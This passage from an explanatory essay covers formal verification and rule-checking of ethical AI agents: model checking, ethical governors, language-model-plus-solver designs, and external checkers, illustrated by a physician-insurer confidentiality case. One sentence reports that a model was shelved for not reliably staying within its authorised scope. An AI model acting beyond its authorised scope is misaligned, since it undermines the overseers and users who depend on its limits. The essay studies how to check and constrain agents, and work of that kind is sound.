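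The tool would detect this fault only if someone had listed disclosure without consent as a harm to prevent. Adding an exception to the duty to inform the insurer would also remove the conflict and protect the patient. Both repairs pass the consistency test, so the hospital has to choose between them on moral grounds. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into logic so that standard solvers can apply them, likewise warns that an ethical review of the entire system is still essential.

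## Checking every course the agent can take

Model checking examines whether a program obeys its rules, which a proof about the rules alone does not show. It searches every state the program can reach to see whether a stated property always holds. It therefore covers combinations and sequences of events that nobody thought to test, as long as the model includes the individual events.

### From a program to a counterexample

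Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, apply this to BDI programs. Their method has five steps:

1. Take the agent's program, with its beliefs, goals and plans.
2. List everything the agent might perceive, and put it in an artificial environment that can supply any combination of these perceptions.
3. Write the property in temporal logic, the logic of what holds at different times. □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "at some moment", and B means "the agent believes".
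4. Run the program through every combination. Wherever the environment could go either way, the checker follows both branches.
5. If a run breaks the property, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. If no run does, the property holds in the model.

One example is a robot that searches for survivors after a disaster. The property proved for it is □(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)), where ∨ means "or". This means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may still have missed a person under the rubble, because the property concerns only what the robot believes.

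The model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs the agent's actual code. Many other model checkers need someone to write a simplified description of the program first, and that description may not match the program. The check also happens before the agent starts work, so it doesn't slow the agent down, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out.

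An exhaustive search is feasible only if the agent bases its decisions on a limited number of facts. An aircraft's speed can take infinitely many values, but the agent that makes the high-level choices may need to know only whether the speed has passed a threshold. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends giving such choices to a separate agent that reasons with explicit symbols. Many of the facts in the physician's case are already yes-or-no. For example, the applicant's consent either covers an illness or does not.

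### Eight situations for the physician's agent

A small invented version of the insurance case has three yes-or-no facts about one illness: whether the insurer has asked about it, whether the applicant's consent covers it, and whether the applicant's statement about it is false. These give eight starting situations.

The physician's agent keeps confidences. It tells the insurer what the medical record contains only if the insurer has asked and the consent covers the illness. The hospital wants to check two properties:

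- Never disclose without consent: □(disclose → covered).
- The insurer is never left deceived: □(false → ◇informed).

For now, the insurer can learn the truth only from this agent.

| Asked | Covered | False | What the agent does | Never disclose without consent | Insurer never left deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Tells the insurer | Holds | Holds |
| Yes | Yes | No | Tells the insurer | Holds | Holds |
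| Yes | No | Yes | Declines to answer | Holds | **Fails** |
| Yes | No | No | Declines to answer | Holds | Holds |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stays silent | Holds | **Fails** |
| No | Yes | No | Stays silent | Holds | Holds |
| No | No | Yes | Stays silent | Holds | **Fails** |
| No | No | No | Stays silent | Holds | Holds |

The agent satisfies the confidentiality property in all eight situations but leaves the insurer deceived in three. If a programmer changed it to correct every false statement, the insurer would never be left deceived, but the agent would disclose without consent in the two situations where the statement is false and the consent does not cover the illness. In those two situations, no agent that can only disclose or not disclose satisfies both properties. The check identifies where the duties conflict, but the hospital still has to decide which duty takes priority.

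In the remaining failure, nobody has asked, but the consent covers the illness, so the agent could volunteer the truth without breaking the confidentiality property as written. But Wiegel's consent form allows the physician to speak only in reply to a concrete question. A property that matched the form would be □(disclose → (asked ∧ covered)). A checker using the looser version would approve an agent that volunteers information the applicant never agreed to release. Under the stricter version, this situation becomes a conflict too.

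The agent could also ask the applicant to correct the form. If the model allows him to refuse forever, the checker will find a run in which he does and the insurer stays deceived. If the designer assumes that every applicant complies, both properties hold and the conflict disappears from the results. That assumption is very optimistic, because the applicant has already made a false statement to get a policy.

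### Sequences that a tester would miss

A person can check eight situations by hand, but the facts can also change while the agent is working. Suppose the agent checks the consent, then fetches the record, then sends the reply. If all three facts can change between steps, there are 512 possible sequences of facts (8 × 8 × 8). In some of them, the applicant withdraws his consent after the agent has checked it. The agent sends the record anyway, so the confidentiality property fails, although it held in every row of the table.

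A tester who never changed the consent form after setting it up would not see this error. The checker's counterexample lists the events in order, which shows the programmer that the agent needs to check the consent again immediately before sending.

Fisher and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a program for controlling a satellite. Gas from a broken fuel line can push the satellite off its path, and the program then has to fix the thruster and plan a way back. If a message ordering the satellite to a different position arrived during the repair, the program could try to move the satellite to two places at once. The researchers discovered the fault when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always get back on its path.

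### Ranking plans by the principles they violate

The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, with colleagues (2016), extended the method to ethical choices in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. They built an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft and verified that it chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. The researchers assume that the agent's ordinary plans, which follow the rules of the air, are ethical. If none of these plans works, the agent gets alternatives from a planner, each with a list of the ethical principles it would violate.

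*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) summarizes how the agent ranks these plans. A plan that violates a principle is worse than one that violates none. If both plans violate principles, the agent sets aside the violations they share and compares the gravest remaining one from each. If those are equally grave, the plan with more violations is worse.

A conference paper that preceded the 2016 article, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes three emergencies, which the researchers worked out with a former air force navigator and a private pilot. Higher numbers mark graver violations:

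| Emergency | Options, with what each violates or risks | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Left: damage to itself (1), runway lights (2). Right: damage to itself (1), a person (3). Straight on: a manned aircraft (4) | Left |
| Another aircraft approaches head-on and turning right has failed | Left: the rule to turn right (2). Return to base: an aircraft (4). Emergency landing: the minimum-height rule (2), objects on the ground (3), an aircraft (4) | Left, then return to base if that fails |
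| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | Field with power lines: damage to itself (1), the minimum-height rule (2), objects on the ground (3), infrastructure (4). Field with people: the minimum-height rule (2), people (5). Empty road: the minimum-height rule (2), infrastructure (4) | Empty road |

Under this ranking, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a graver one, whereas enough of them could for Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot. But the agent checks only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly, so it is as rigid as a fixed ranking of duties unless someone writes separate principles for minor and serious cases.

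### What the aircraft proofs covered

For the approaching aircraft, the researchers let every evasive manoeuvre succeed or fail and let the intruder appear or disappear at any time. They then proved four properties, one for each principle at stake. The one about hitting objects on the ground is

□(B concern(φ<sub>3</sub>) → B others_violate([φ<sub>3</sub>, φ<sub>4</sub>]))

Here φ<sub>3</sub> is the principle against hitting objects on the ground, and φ<sub>4</sub> is the more serious principle against hitting an aircraft. If the agent's chosen plan violates φ<sub>3</sub>, every plan it has not yet tried must violate φ<sub>3</sub> or φ<sub>4</sub>. Each of the four checks explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

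The agent can satisfy all four properties and still make the worse choice. Suppose turning left has failed, and the agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. The landing is worse because it violates two more principles than returning does. The four properties still hold, however, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft. The researchers mention that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice.

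The paper's text and its printed program give different ranks for the outcomes of the brake failure. In the text, hitting a manned aircraft has the gravest rank, 4, and damage to the agent's own aircraft has rank 1. The program swaps these ranks, so an agent that followed it would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. This is probably a slip in the listing, but a proof that the agent always chooses the plan its policy ranks best would succeed with either version, so it would not reveal the error.

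To catch a reversed ranking, someone has to check particular choices that people agree on. According to Dennis, the researchers did this too, by fixing a set of landing sites and what each landing would damage, varying which sites were available, and checking that the aircraft landed on a road only if there was no empty field. They also ran a more abstract check, in which the plans had no names and the checker tried every combination of violated principles.

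### Ethical governors

An ethical governor is a separate component that examines the actions a system proposes and blocks or replaces the unethical ones. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the idea to Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which designed a governor for autonomous weapons and later adapted it to health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss their expressions and may treat them worse. The adapted governor monitors for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and intervenes with a remark or a gesture.

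In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) checked a governor for a robot that can save people from falling into a hole. They modelled the scene on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. Two people each have a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step, and the robot can divert them by getting close. The governor simulates each possible move, keeps those with the best outcome for people, and then narrows these to the ones with the best outcome for the robot. The robot makes whichever remaining move brings it closest to its goal.

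The researchers used AJPF to prove that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person in danger. They used a second tool to calculate probabilities and found that one person never fell and the other fell with a probability of about 72%. They could prove a weaker claim, roughly that a person doesn't fall if the robot always has a safe path to them when it believes they are in danger.

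They also checked the governor on its own, without the grid. It had to choose among four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a person falls, the robot falls, a person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That allows 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. In every case, the governor chose an action that would let a person fall only when all four actions would. This proof doesn't depend on where the hole is, so it would also apply in a different building. But it takes the predicted outcomes as given, so a governor that predicts badly can still pass the check.

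In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tested a later governor on physical robots. They gave a small humanoid robot Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to keep humans from harm, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. The researchers chose these laws because the laws are simple and well known, not because they thought them adequate. A second robot played the human and walked towards danger. The first robot intercepted it, even when the first had been ordered to go elsewhere.

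The researchers proved one property for each law. For example, if the robot chooses a task that takes it further from where a human ordered it to go, the alternative would have put the human in more danger. With two tasks to choose from, each check explored 1,192 states and took 43 to 52 seconds. With three tasks, the number of combinations grew so much that they stopped the check after a week. The governor adds three tasks of its own whenever it predicts that the human will get too close to danger, so the completed proofs do not cover the choices the robot faces in an emergency.

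An attempt to prove that the robot always eventually chooses a task also failed, but for a less worrying reason. The artificial environment could produce comparisons in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1, in which case the robot chooses none. Ordinary distance measurements would probably never produce such a circle. A counterexample may therefore come from a fault in the model instead of the program, and someone has to examine it to find out which.

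Neither governor can yet handle the physician's problem. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their 2015 governor treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which is too simple when privacy competes with a duty to report. Dennis and Fisher add that simulation is unlikely to predict privacy risks well in small groups such as families and health workers. In the insurance case, a governor would have to predict who will learn about the illness after the letter reaches the insurer.

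### A smart home that would not evacuate

Many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer, so it is hard to state what a program should be proved to do. One response is to ask the people affected for their values and priorities, write these into the program and have the same people approve them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, reject the claim that such a program would be correct by construction and need no further proof. They base this on a fault they found in their own work.

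The fault arose in Juno, a system that Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues presented in a 2021 study of machine ethics in changing contexts. In one example, a smart home, the value of an outcome could depend on the context. Being able to see, for instance, was worth either 0 or 2. The home followed the doctrine of double effect, which among other things forbids using something bad as a means to something good.

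Suppose there is a fire at night, and the home needs to turn on the lights so that people can see to leave the house safely. In a simplified version of the example, having the lights on has a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a value of 10. The doctrine forbids turning on the lights because that would use a small harm as the means to a much larger good, so the home does not evacuate people.

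The values and causal links look reasonable, and a resident could easily have approved them. The researchers found the problem when they tried to verify that the home always evacuates in a fire, day or night.

They then couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of having the lights on, rather than a means to the evacuation. This doesn't seem to be enough in the simplified example as printed, because the doctrine also requires an action to have an intended result with a positive value. The only intended result listed for an evacuation is that people leave the house, which has no stated value of its own. If that value is taken as zero, the home still won't start an evacuation until someone adds safety to the intended results. Even a reader looking for faults could easily miss this, which supports Dennis and Fisher's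 argument that approval cannot replace a proof.

### What to prove when people disagree

Dennis and Fisher propose two kinds of property that don't require agreement on every dilemma. The first kind establishes that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, often by showing that it always chooses the least bad option according to that theory. The aircraft's four properties are of this kind. The second kind tests whether the program has the right rules, using scenarios in which people agree on the answer, such as evacuating a burning house.

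Both kinds can be applied to the physician's agent. If the hospital ranks confidentiality above correction, the agent will sometimes leave the insurer deceived. But it should do so only where disclosure would break the applicant's confidence:

□(left_deceived → ¬covered)

Under the looser confidentiality rule from the eight-situation example, the agent satisfies this property in the two situations where the duties conflict. It fails the property where nobody has asked and the consent covers the illness, because it could have told the insurer the truth without breaking that rule. Unlike the demand that the insurer never be left deceived, this property distinguishes a fault in the agent from a dilemma.

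An insurer that ranks correction first could instead check that the agent discloses information without consent only to correct a false statement. The two sides would still disagree about the ranking, but each could check whether the agent follows its stated ranking.

They could base the first scenarios on conduct that both accept. For example, the agent should never tell the insurer that a form is correct when it believes otherwise, or send the applicant's record to a marketing firm. Such properties rule out some bad programs but do not determine what the agent should do about a concealed illness. Adding more scenarios will not help if people disagree about those too.

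Dennis and Fisher also consider programs that learn their users' values. If the program stores these values as explicit rules or priorities, it could recheck them after every change and alert someone when they conflict with standard ethics. Dennis and Fisher have not tested this idea.

### When the proof holds and the agent still does wrong

A proof about the agent's choices can hold even when the agent's beliefs are wrong. Fisher and colleagues accept this because they argue that nobody can model the real world exactly, and that people also count as behaving safely if they make the safest decision they can with the information they have. They aim to show that the agent never knowingly chooses something bad.

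This division of labour is sensible, but it only partly protects patients. Suppose a clerk records consent for "heart" as consent for "all conditions", and the agent then sends the insurer a psychiatric history. The agent has still satisfied □(disclose → B covered), because it believed that the consent covered the disclosure. Fisher and colleagues want a separate analysis of how accurate the agent's beliefs are. For an aircraft, engineers can test the sensors. In insurance, the equivalent of a sensor is often a person who decides what a message is about, and most of the legal clauses that DeYoung and colleagues encoded depend on such decisions.

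The model must also fit the place where the agent works. The governor for the robot and the hole shows how large the difference can be, since researchers had earlier tried a similar design on physical robots:

| | Grid model | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person saved | 100% | About 58% of runs |
| Both people saved | About 28% | 9% of runs |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can reach any square in one step. A hospital's model could have a less obvious flaw, such as leaving out the bills from which an insurer can work out a diagnosis.

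The property itself may also be wrong, as the looser confidentiality rule was. Few physicians can read temporal logic, so they would find it harder to spot a mistake in a formula than in a sentence. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the properties into ordinary language so that the people concerned can compare them with what they asked for. This would help, though the smart home's designers missed the fault in their model, which was fairly easy to read.

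### From one agent to an institution

Dennis and Fisher's programs ran aircraft, satellites, small robots and a smart home, but none handled an insurer's forms or a hospital's records. In *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, Bonnet, Mermet and Simon work on proving that an agent follows an ethical rule when moral rules conflict. They cite the growing use of autonomous agents in hospitals as a reason for this work, but that does not show the method works in one. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, which represent a process as tokens moving through a network, to specify and check ethical decisions that depend on risk. It adds to the available methods but does not show that any of them works at the scale of an institution.

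Scale is an obstacle, since the check on Asimov's laws could not finish once a third task was added. Fisher and colleagues make the problem smaller by checking one agent at a time and combining the results by proof. In their rescue example, one robot finds survivors and another lifts the rubble. They assume that whenever the lifting robot sets out to free someone, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. With this assumption, they proved that a message about a trapped person always leads the lifting robot to believe that the person is free.

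An insurer could check its agents separately in the same way, but it would have to choose the combined property carefully. Separate proofs would not reveal a leak like the one from the help desk to the bank, in which every agent may be following its own rules. To find such a leak, the insurer would have to state that the bank must learn nothing about the buyer's health and include the help desk's progress reports in the model.

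## Letting a language model apply the rules

Model checking requires facts that someone has already reduced to yes or no. A person has to read the applicant's consent form and enter whether it covers an illness, just as the programmers at Delft had to label every act in advance. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can read the form directly, as well as hospital rules that no one has yet put into logic. Researchers combine language models with the older formal tools in several ways, which differ in who or what makes the decision.

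### The physician's letter under three designs

In the physician's case, the insurer has written to ask about the applicant's heart, but the record also shows the concealed illness, which the consent does not cover. Suppose the hospital has ranked confidentiality above correction.

In the simplest design, the model receives the hospital's rules, the consent form, the letter and the record, and writes the reply. It has to work out what the sender wants to know, which rules apply, and which rule prevails if they conflict. Even if it gets all this right, it may reveal the secret in an aside, such as "his heart is sound, considering his other condition".

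In another design, the model only translates the rules into formulas, once, and the documents into facts, for each case. A solver then derives what the physician may disclose. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes such a system for reviewing contracts, in which every fact in a formula corresponds to a yes-or-no question about the document. In the physician's case, one question would be "Does the consent form cover the illness?" If the model wrongly answers yes, the solver will derive a permission that the applicant never gave, even though its reasoning is valid.

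The model can also act as an agent that looks up the record, drafts the reply and sends it, while a separate checker tests each action against formal rules and blocks any that break them. The checker might receive the reply's recipient, the patient's number and the reply's topic. If the model labels the topic "heart" but mentions the other illness in the text, the reply still goes out unless something also examines the text.

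Errors can enter each design at these points:

| Step | The model decides | A solver decides | A checker tests each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | The model misreads a fact | The model misreads a fact | The model misreads or mislabels a fact |
| Applying the rules | The model picks the wrong rule | The translation of a rule is wrong | The translation is wrong, or no rule covers the action |
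| Settling the conflict of duties | The model may rank them differently next time | The formulas contain the wrong ranking | The model may make a poor choice that the checker allows |
| Writing the reply | The text reveals too much | The text reveals too much, if a model writes it | The text contains details outside the checker's fields |

### The right result by the wrong procedure

The most relevant recent test of agents under written rules is *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including insurance and health care. Each model talked to a simulated customer and used software tools to complete the request. The researchers scored the final record separately from the procedure, which included giving required notices, checking authority before acting and making no unsupported promises.

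| | Correct final record | Correct record and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| All 840 runs | 69.3% | 13.8% |
| Insurance (140 runs) | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Health care (140 runs) | 13.6% | 2.1% |

The best model tested, GLM-5.1, passed both checks in 21.7% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20.8%. The test did not include the strongest models of autumn 2026 as agents, so these figures don't show how well the best available system would do.

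In one insurance run, GPT-5.4-mini filed the correct request to review a car as a total loss, but it never checked whether the person reporting the damage had authority to do so. It also gave the required notices for a first draft without properly carrying them over to the corrected one. The physician's agent could similarly succeed by luck if it sent the insurer only the facts about the heart without opening the consent form. Someone who checked only the letter would approve it, but the same agent might disclose too much if the next applicant's form were narrower.

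Some failures in the test were less serious. One insurance rule, which comes from an institution's workflow, requires the agent to read a summary of the policy before it checks the reporter's authority. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the 88 insurance runs that had a correct record but a faulty procedure.

Another model judged most of the requirements about wording. When Yu and colleagues compared this judge with an expert on 120 trial runs, the judge was slightly more lenient overall. Their percentages imply that it passed 33 runs and the expert passed 27. However, the expert was a software engineer, and the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge. Genesys, a customer-service software company, paid for part of the work and employs one of the researchers.

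A language model that is accurate on single rules can still make mistakes on many insurance claims, because each claim requires many judgements. *InsClaimBench* (2026) contains 3,780 cases based on real car, property and health claims, with 86,656 judgements about whether a rule applies, or about 23 per case. Six models became less reliable as these judgements were combined into larger decisions and then into a payout. If a model got each judgement right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 23 right in only about 79% of cases. Real errors are probably not independent, and some don't affect the payout.

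### Finding the rule and reasoning with it

*PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), which builds on contextual integrity, tests language models on real privacy cases under several laws. Models judged legality better when given the applicable regulation and the details of who sends what to whom. Asking them to reason step by step, or having software retrieve legal text for them, did not help consistently.

*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) lets models search a file of rules instead of giving them all the rules at once. On hard problems about how much US federal tax someone owes, accuracy rose from 30% to 60% for GPT-5.2 and from 36% to 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 34% to 11% for Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open-weight model. The researchers counted any attempt longer than ten minutes as wrong, which may explain part of the fall. They also ran GPT-5.2 with its extended reasoning switched off,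 so it could probably have done better. Still, a hospital can't assume that giving a model more tools will make it more accurate.

Training is another option. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a prompt that makes a model consider whether a flow of information suits its context before responding to a request. The researchers then reinforced this behaviour on invented cases and tested the model on benchmarks derived from human feedback. As with surveys of privacy norms, a good score shows only that the model's answers match what respondents accept.

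Tests of reasoning about obligation and permission are designed to detect a more basic fault. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classic puzzle from psychology. Given the rule that the guard must unlock the door if it is sunny, the model has to choose which of four cards could reveal a breach: "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving". The correct cards are "sunny" and "guard leaving". Three of nine models chose correctly, and three others picked the two cards that the rule mentions. The paper includes this item as an example of an error, so the result doesn't show how often the models fail.

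An auditor who reasoned like this about the physician would check the wrong cases. The physician must stay silent about any illness the consent does not cover, so the auditor should check cases in which the consent does not cover the illness and cases in which the physician disclosed something. Checking cases in which he stayed silent can't uncover a breach.

The answer key for such a test also depends on a choice of logic. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the paradox about mailing or burning a letter as a sample item. The key marks the inference as invalid, although it is valid in standard deontic logic. A theorem prover that applied the axioms of DEAL faithfully would therefore get this item wrong.

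### Turning policies into programs

A model that translates rules well could in principle combine its knowledge of language with the reliability of a solver. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on a simplified hospital-cash policy with nine claims. The models either answered directly, translated the policy and claims into Prolog (a programming language of facts and rules), or translated only the policy, with an expert's list of the facts that any claim would contain:

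| Model | Answers directly | Translates alone | Translates with an expert's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| OpenAI o1 (preview version in the first two columns) | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |

These models are now old, but their mistakes are instructive. The policy excludes injuries that arise from police service. One claim concerned an off-duty police officer whose son had bitten him on the ankle. When answering directly, most models wrongly refused the claim every time. When DeepSeek-R1 translated the policy alone, it sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so a claimant over 80 was excluded only if he had also been hurt in an excluded activity.

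Expert guidance removed most such errors on this short policy, but the claims in that test were already in Prolog, so it did not cover reading a new claim. On two longer sets of rules about fertility treatment, OpenAI o1 scored 95% and 87%, while GPT-4o scored 56% and 37%. One rule required a recent hormone test for patients aged 39 or over and changed how strictly to read earlier tests for patients aged 40 or over. GPT-4o's program included the second age limit but left out the first. The program would still have run normally, and a reviewer would have had to compare it closely with the policy to notice the omission.

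A larger study suggests that finding the right passage can matter more than translating it into rules. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) tested ways of determining whether seven health plans covered 814 medical procedures. GPT-4.1 was right in 82% of cases when it read a whole plan. A program of rules that GPT-4.1 wrote from selected passages was right in 87%. When GPT-4.1 read the selected passages and answered directly, it was right in 92%, five percentage points more than the program.

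Pokharel and colleagues estimate that running the rules on 11,000 procedures costs $22, compared with $9,680 for GPT-4.1 with the same passages. In 73.5% of the program's errors, the rule it applied left out a relevant attribute of the procedure, and in the rest no suitable rule existed. One of the researchers works at Optum, a health-services company, and the data are internal, so the accuracy and savings remain a company's claims until outsiders can repeat the test. The system shows the rule to reviewers, who make the decision.

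Translation does not consistently help on harder problems either. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about tax, baggage fees, immigration and housing law, with a hard subset for each field. On the hard tax calculations, writing a Prolog program without being shown worked examples raised GPT-5.1's score from 15.9% to 44.0% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 41.2% to 21.9%. This subset has only 35 problems, so the margins of error are wide.

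Dou and colleagues also examined the programs written for problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, about half came from applying the right rule to wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status. A solver would run a program with either kind of error without detecting it.

### Why a proof does not cover the translation

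A solver's conclusions are guaranteed to be true only if the formulas and facts it starts from are true. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which describes a system for checking eligibility under legislation, guarantees only that the system carries out the compiled formula correctly. It treats whether that formula matches the legislation as a separate problem. *VeriFin* (2026) makes the same point about financial claims, where a mistake in parsing the text can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

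*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives exact terms for how well a formula captures a rule. Let ⟦η⟧ be the set of behaviours that a person intends by a rule in ordinary language, and ⟦ψ⟧ the set that the formula ψ allows. The formula is sound if ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, meaning it allows only intended behaviour, and complete if ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧, meaning it allows all intended behaviour. A correct translation is both sound and complete.

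The looser and stricter confidentiality rules from the model-checking example illustrate these terms, if the hospital intends the stricter one:

| Formula | Sound | Complete | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| disclose → covered | No | Yes | The agent may volunteer covered facts that nobody asked about |
| ¬disclose | Yes | No | The agent may never answer, even with consent |
| disclose → (asked ∧ covered) | Yes | Yes | The agent may do what the hospital intended |

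A solver can prove that any two of these formulas differ, but it cannot check whether any of them matches the hospital's intention, ⟦η⟧, which exists only in the minds of the people who wrote the rule. A second model could translate the formula back into English, but someone would still have to judge whether the English matched that intention.

People can check a translation of the rules once and reuse it. In *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (2026), a model drafts a formula for each HIPAA requirement and an expert checks it before use. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) likewise uses a model only once per contract, to translate it into a fixed form. But the facts of each new case also need translating, and experts won't check the facts of every case if the system is meant to save their time.

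Missing facts are a particular danger because a patient can pass the check without them. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) illustrates the usual method with a trial that accepts patients aged 18 or over. The model writes one statement for the requirement and another for the patient's age, 52. The solver Z3 finds the two consistent, so the patient is eligible. If the model left out the age, Z3 would still find no contradiction, since some ages satisfy the requirement.

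With the same method, a consent form that the model failed to read would look like consent. A safer program would add "the consent does not cover the illness" to the record and allow disclosure only if the solver found a contradiction. As described, the method has Z3 return errors to the model only for faulty syntax or types, so a missing or wrong age would not trigger a correction.

### A checker around the agent

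When a model acts instead of only advising, a checker can stop some mistakes before they take effect. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A checker outside the model doesn't depend on the model being willing or able to follow instructions, as long as every relevant action must pass through the checker.

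*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates an agent's written instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. One rule blocks any medication order whose subject is not a patient. It checks only the form of the entry, so by itself it would allow an order for the wrong patient. Another rule requires confirmation of an allergy check before the order, but it relies on a flag to record that confirmation. If the flag is wrong, the patient may receive a dangerous drug even though the checker enforced the rule correctly.

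Many instructions are too vague to check with code. *interwhen* (2026) turns a shop's rule that refunds for cancelled orders must go to the original payment source into code, but notes that "respond as soon as possible" is harder to check. The physician's consent form has a similarly vague phrase, which allows him to discuss the applicant's data only as far as the application requires. Somebody has to replace that phrase with a list of permitted topics or send doubtful cases to a person.

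A checker is also of limited use for enforcing duties to act. It can stop the agent from telling the insurer about the illness, but it can't make the agent ask the applicant to correct his form. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that τ²-bench, a widely used test of service agents, includes tasks in which the agent must refuse and others in which it must make the right change. An agent that refused everything would fail the second kind, but a checker that only blocks actions wouldn't flag it.

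CXBench shows this limit in practice. In its standard setting, the agent could only prepare a request, and the surrounding software submitted it after the customer had confirmed the details. This safeguard guaranteed confirmation but not the other required steps, so only 13.8% of runs passed both checks. GPT-5.4 passed both checks in 20.8% of runs with the safeguard, and in 18.3% when it could submit requests itself and the researchers ignored the rules about submission. That difference could easily be chance. The paper is also unclear about how the two sets of runs were produced, so the comparison is weak evidence.

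Another kind of checker examines the model's evidence. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) first applies fixed rules on how often a clinic may bill for an item and which items it may not bill together. A model then assesses whether the patient's record supports each item and must quote the record word for word. The software discards any quotation that is not in the record. If none remain, it marks the item as incomplete instead of accepting the model's verdict.

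The physician's agent could work under the same requirement and quote the part of the consent form that covers each fact before disclosing it. This would stop it from inventing consent. But quoting "my heart condition" exactly doesn't establish that a particular fact in the record is about the heart.

### What the model adds and what it takes away

The Delft agents relied on a programmer's labels for that last judgement. A language model can probably recognise that a bank could learn something about a buyer's health from "waiting for blood tests", or that propranolol in a patient's record may point to a heart condition or to anxiety. No programmer could list all such connections in advance. The errors in DeonticBench show that models still often fail at this task when the rules are difficult, but the older agents could not attempt it.

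In exchange, the institution gives up the guarantee that the same claim always gets the same answer. Among the models that answered Kant and colleagues' questions directly, DeepSeek-R1 got one claim right in three of ten trials. Five others had the same score in all ten trials but missed the same two claims each time, so repeating a question is a poor way to find errors. According to *SCOPE* (2026), when a model reads a whole policy, its verdicts vary more as the number of clauses grows. The paper's system instead uses ordinary code to combine answers to narrow questions. But a stronger model labels the examples used to correct this code, so the code can inherit that model's mistakes.

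With a language model, the institution can also no longer check every case. The physician's small agent had eight starting situations. If a language model's vocabulary has 50,000 word pieces, the number of possible letters 1,000 pieces long has 4,699 digits. A model checker cannot try them all, and the language model has no short list of plans for grouping them into a few kinds.

A solver or checker that uses the three facts "asked", "covered" and "false" is small enough to check exhaustively even if a language model supplies the facts, but the proof covers only what happens after the model has read the documents. Suppose the model wrongly reports consent in 2% of the cases where the applicant has not given it. If the agent tries to disclose an illness in 1,000 such cases, a checker that relies on those reports would allow about 20 of the disclosures, even if its logic is correct.

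## Deciding how far to rely on the agent

A checker that lets through 20 wrongful disclosures in 1,000 attempts may be good enough for an experiment on invented patients, but a hospital that sends real letters needs a better one. How much better depends on what the agent may do on its own. In their 2009 paper, Wiegel and van den Berg advise developers to start in narrow domains and use the agents first as advisers. Developers are less likely to overlook an act the agent will face if the domain is narrow, and a person can discard bad advice if the agent only advises.

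### Four degrees of authority

A hospital could give an agent four degrees of authority over the attending physician's reply to the insurer:

| Degree | What the agent may do | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | Answer invented letters | The code follows the theory, and other researchers can repeat the experiment |
| Adviser | Draft a reply for the physician | Physicians decide better with it than without it, and notice when it is wrong |
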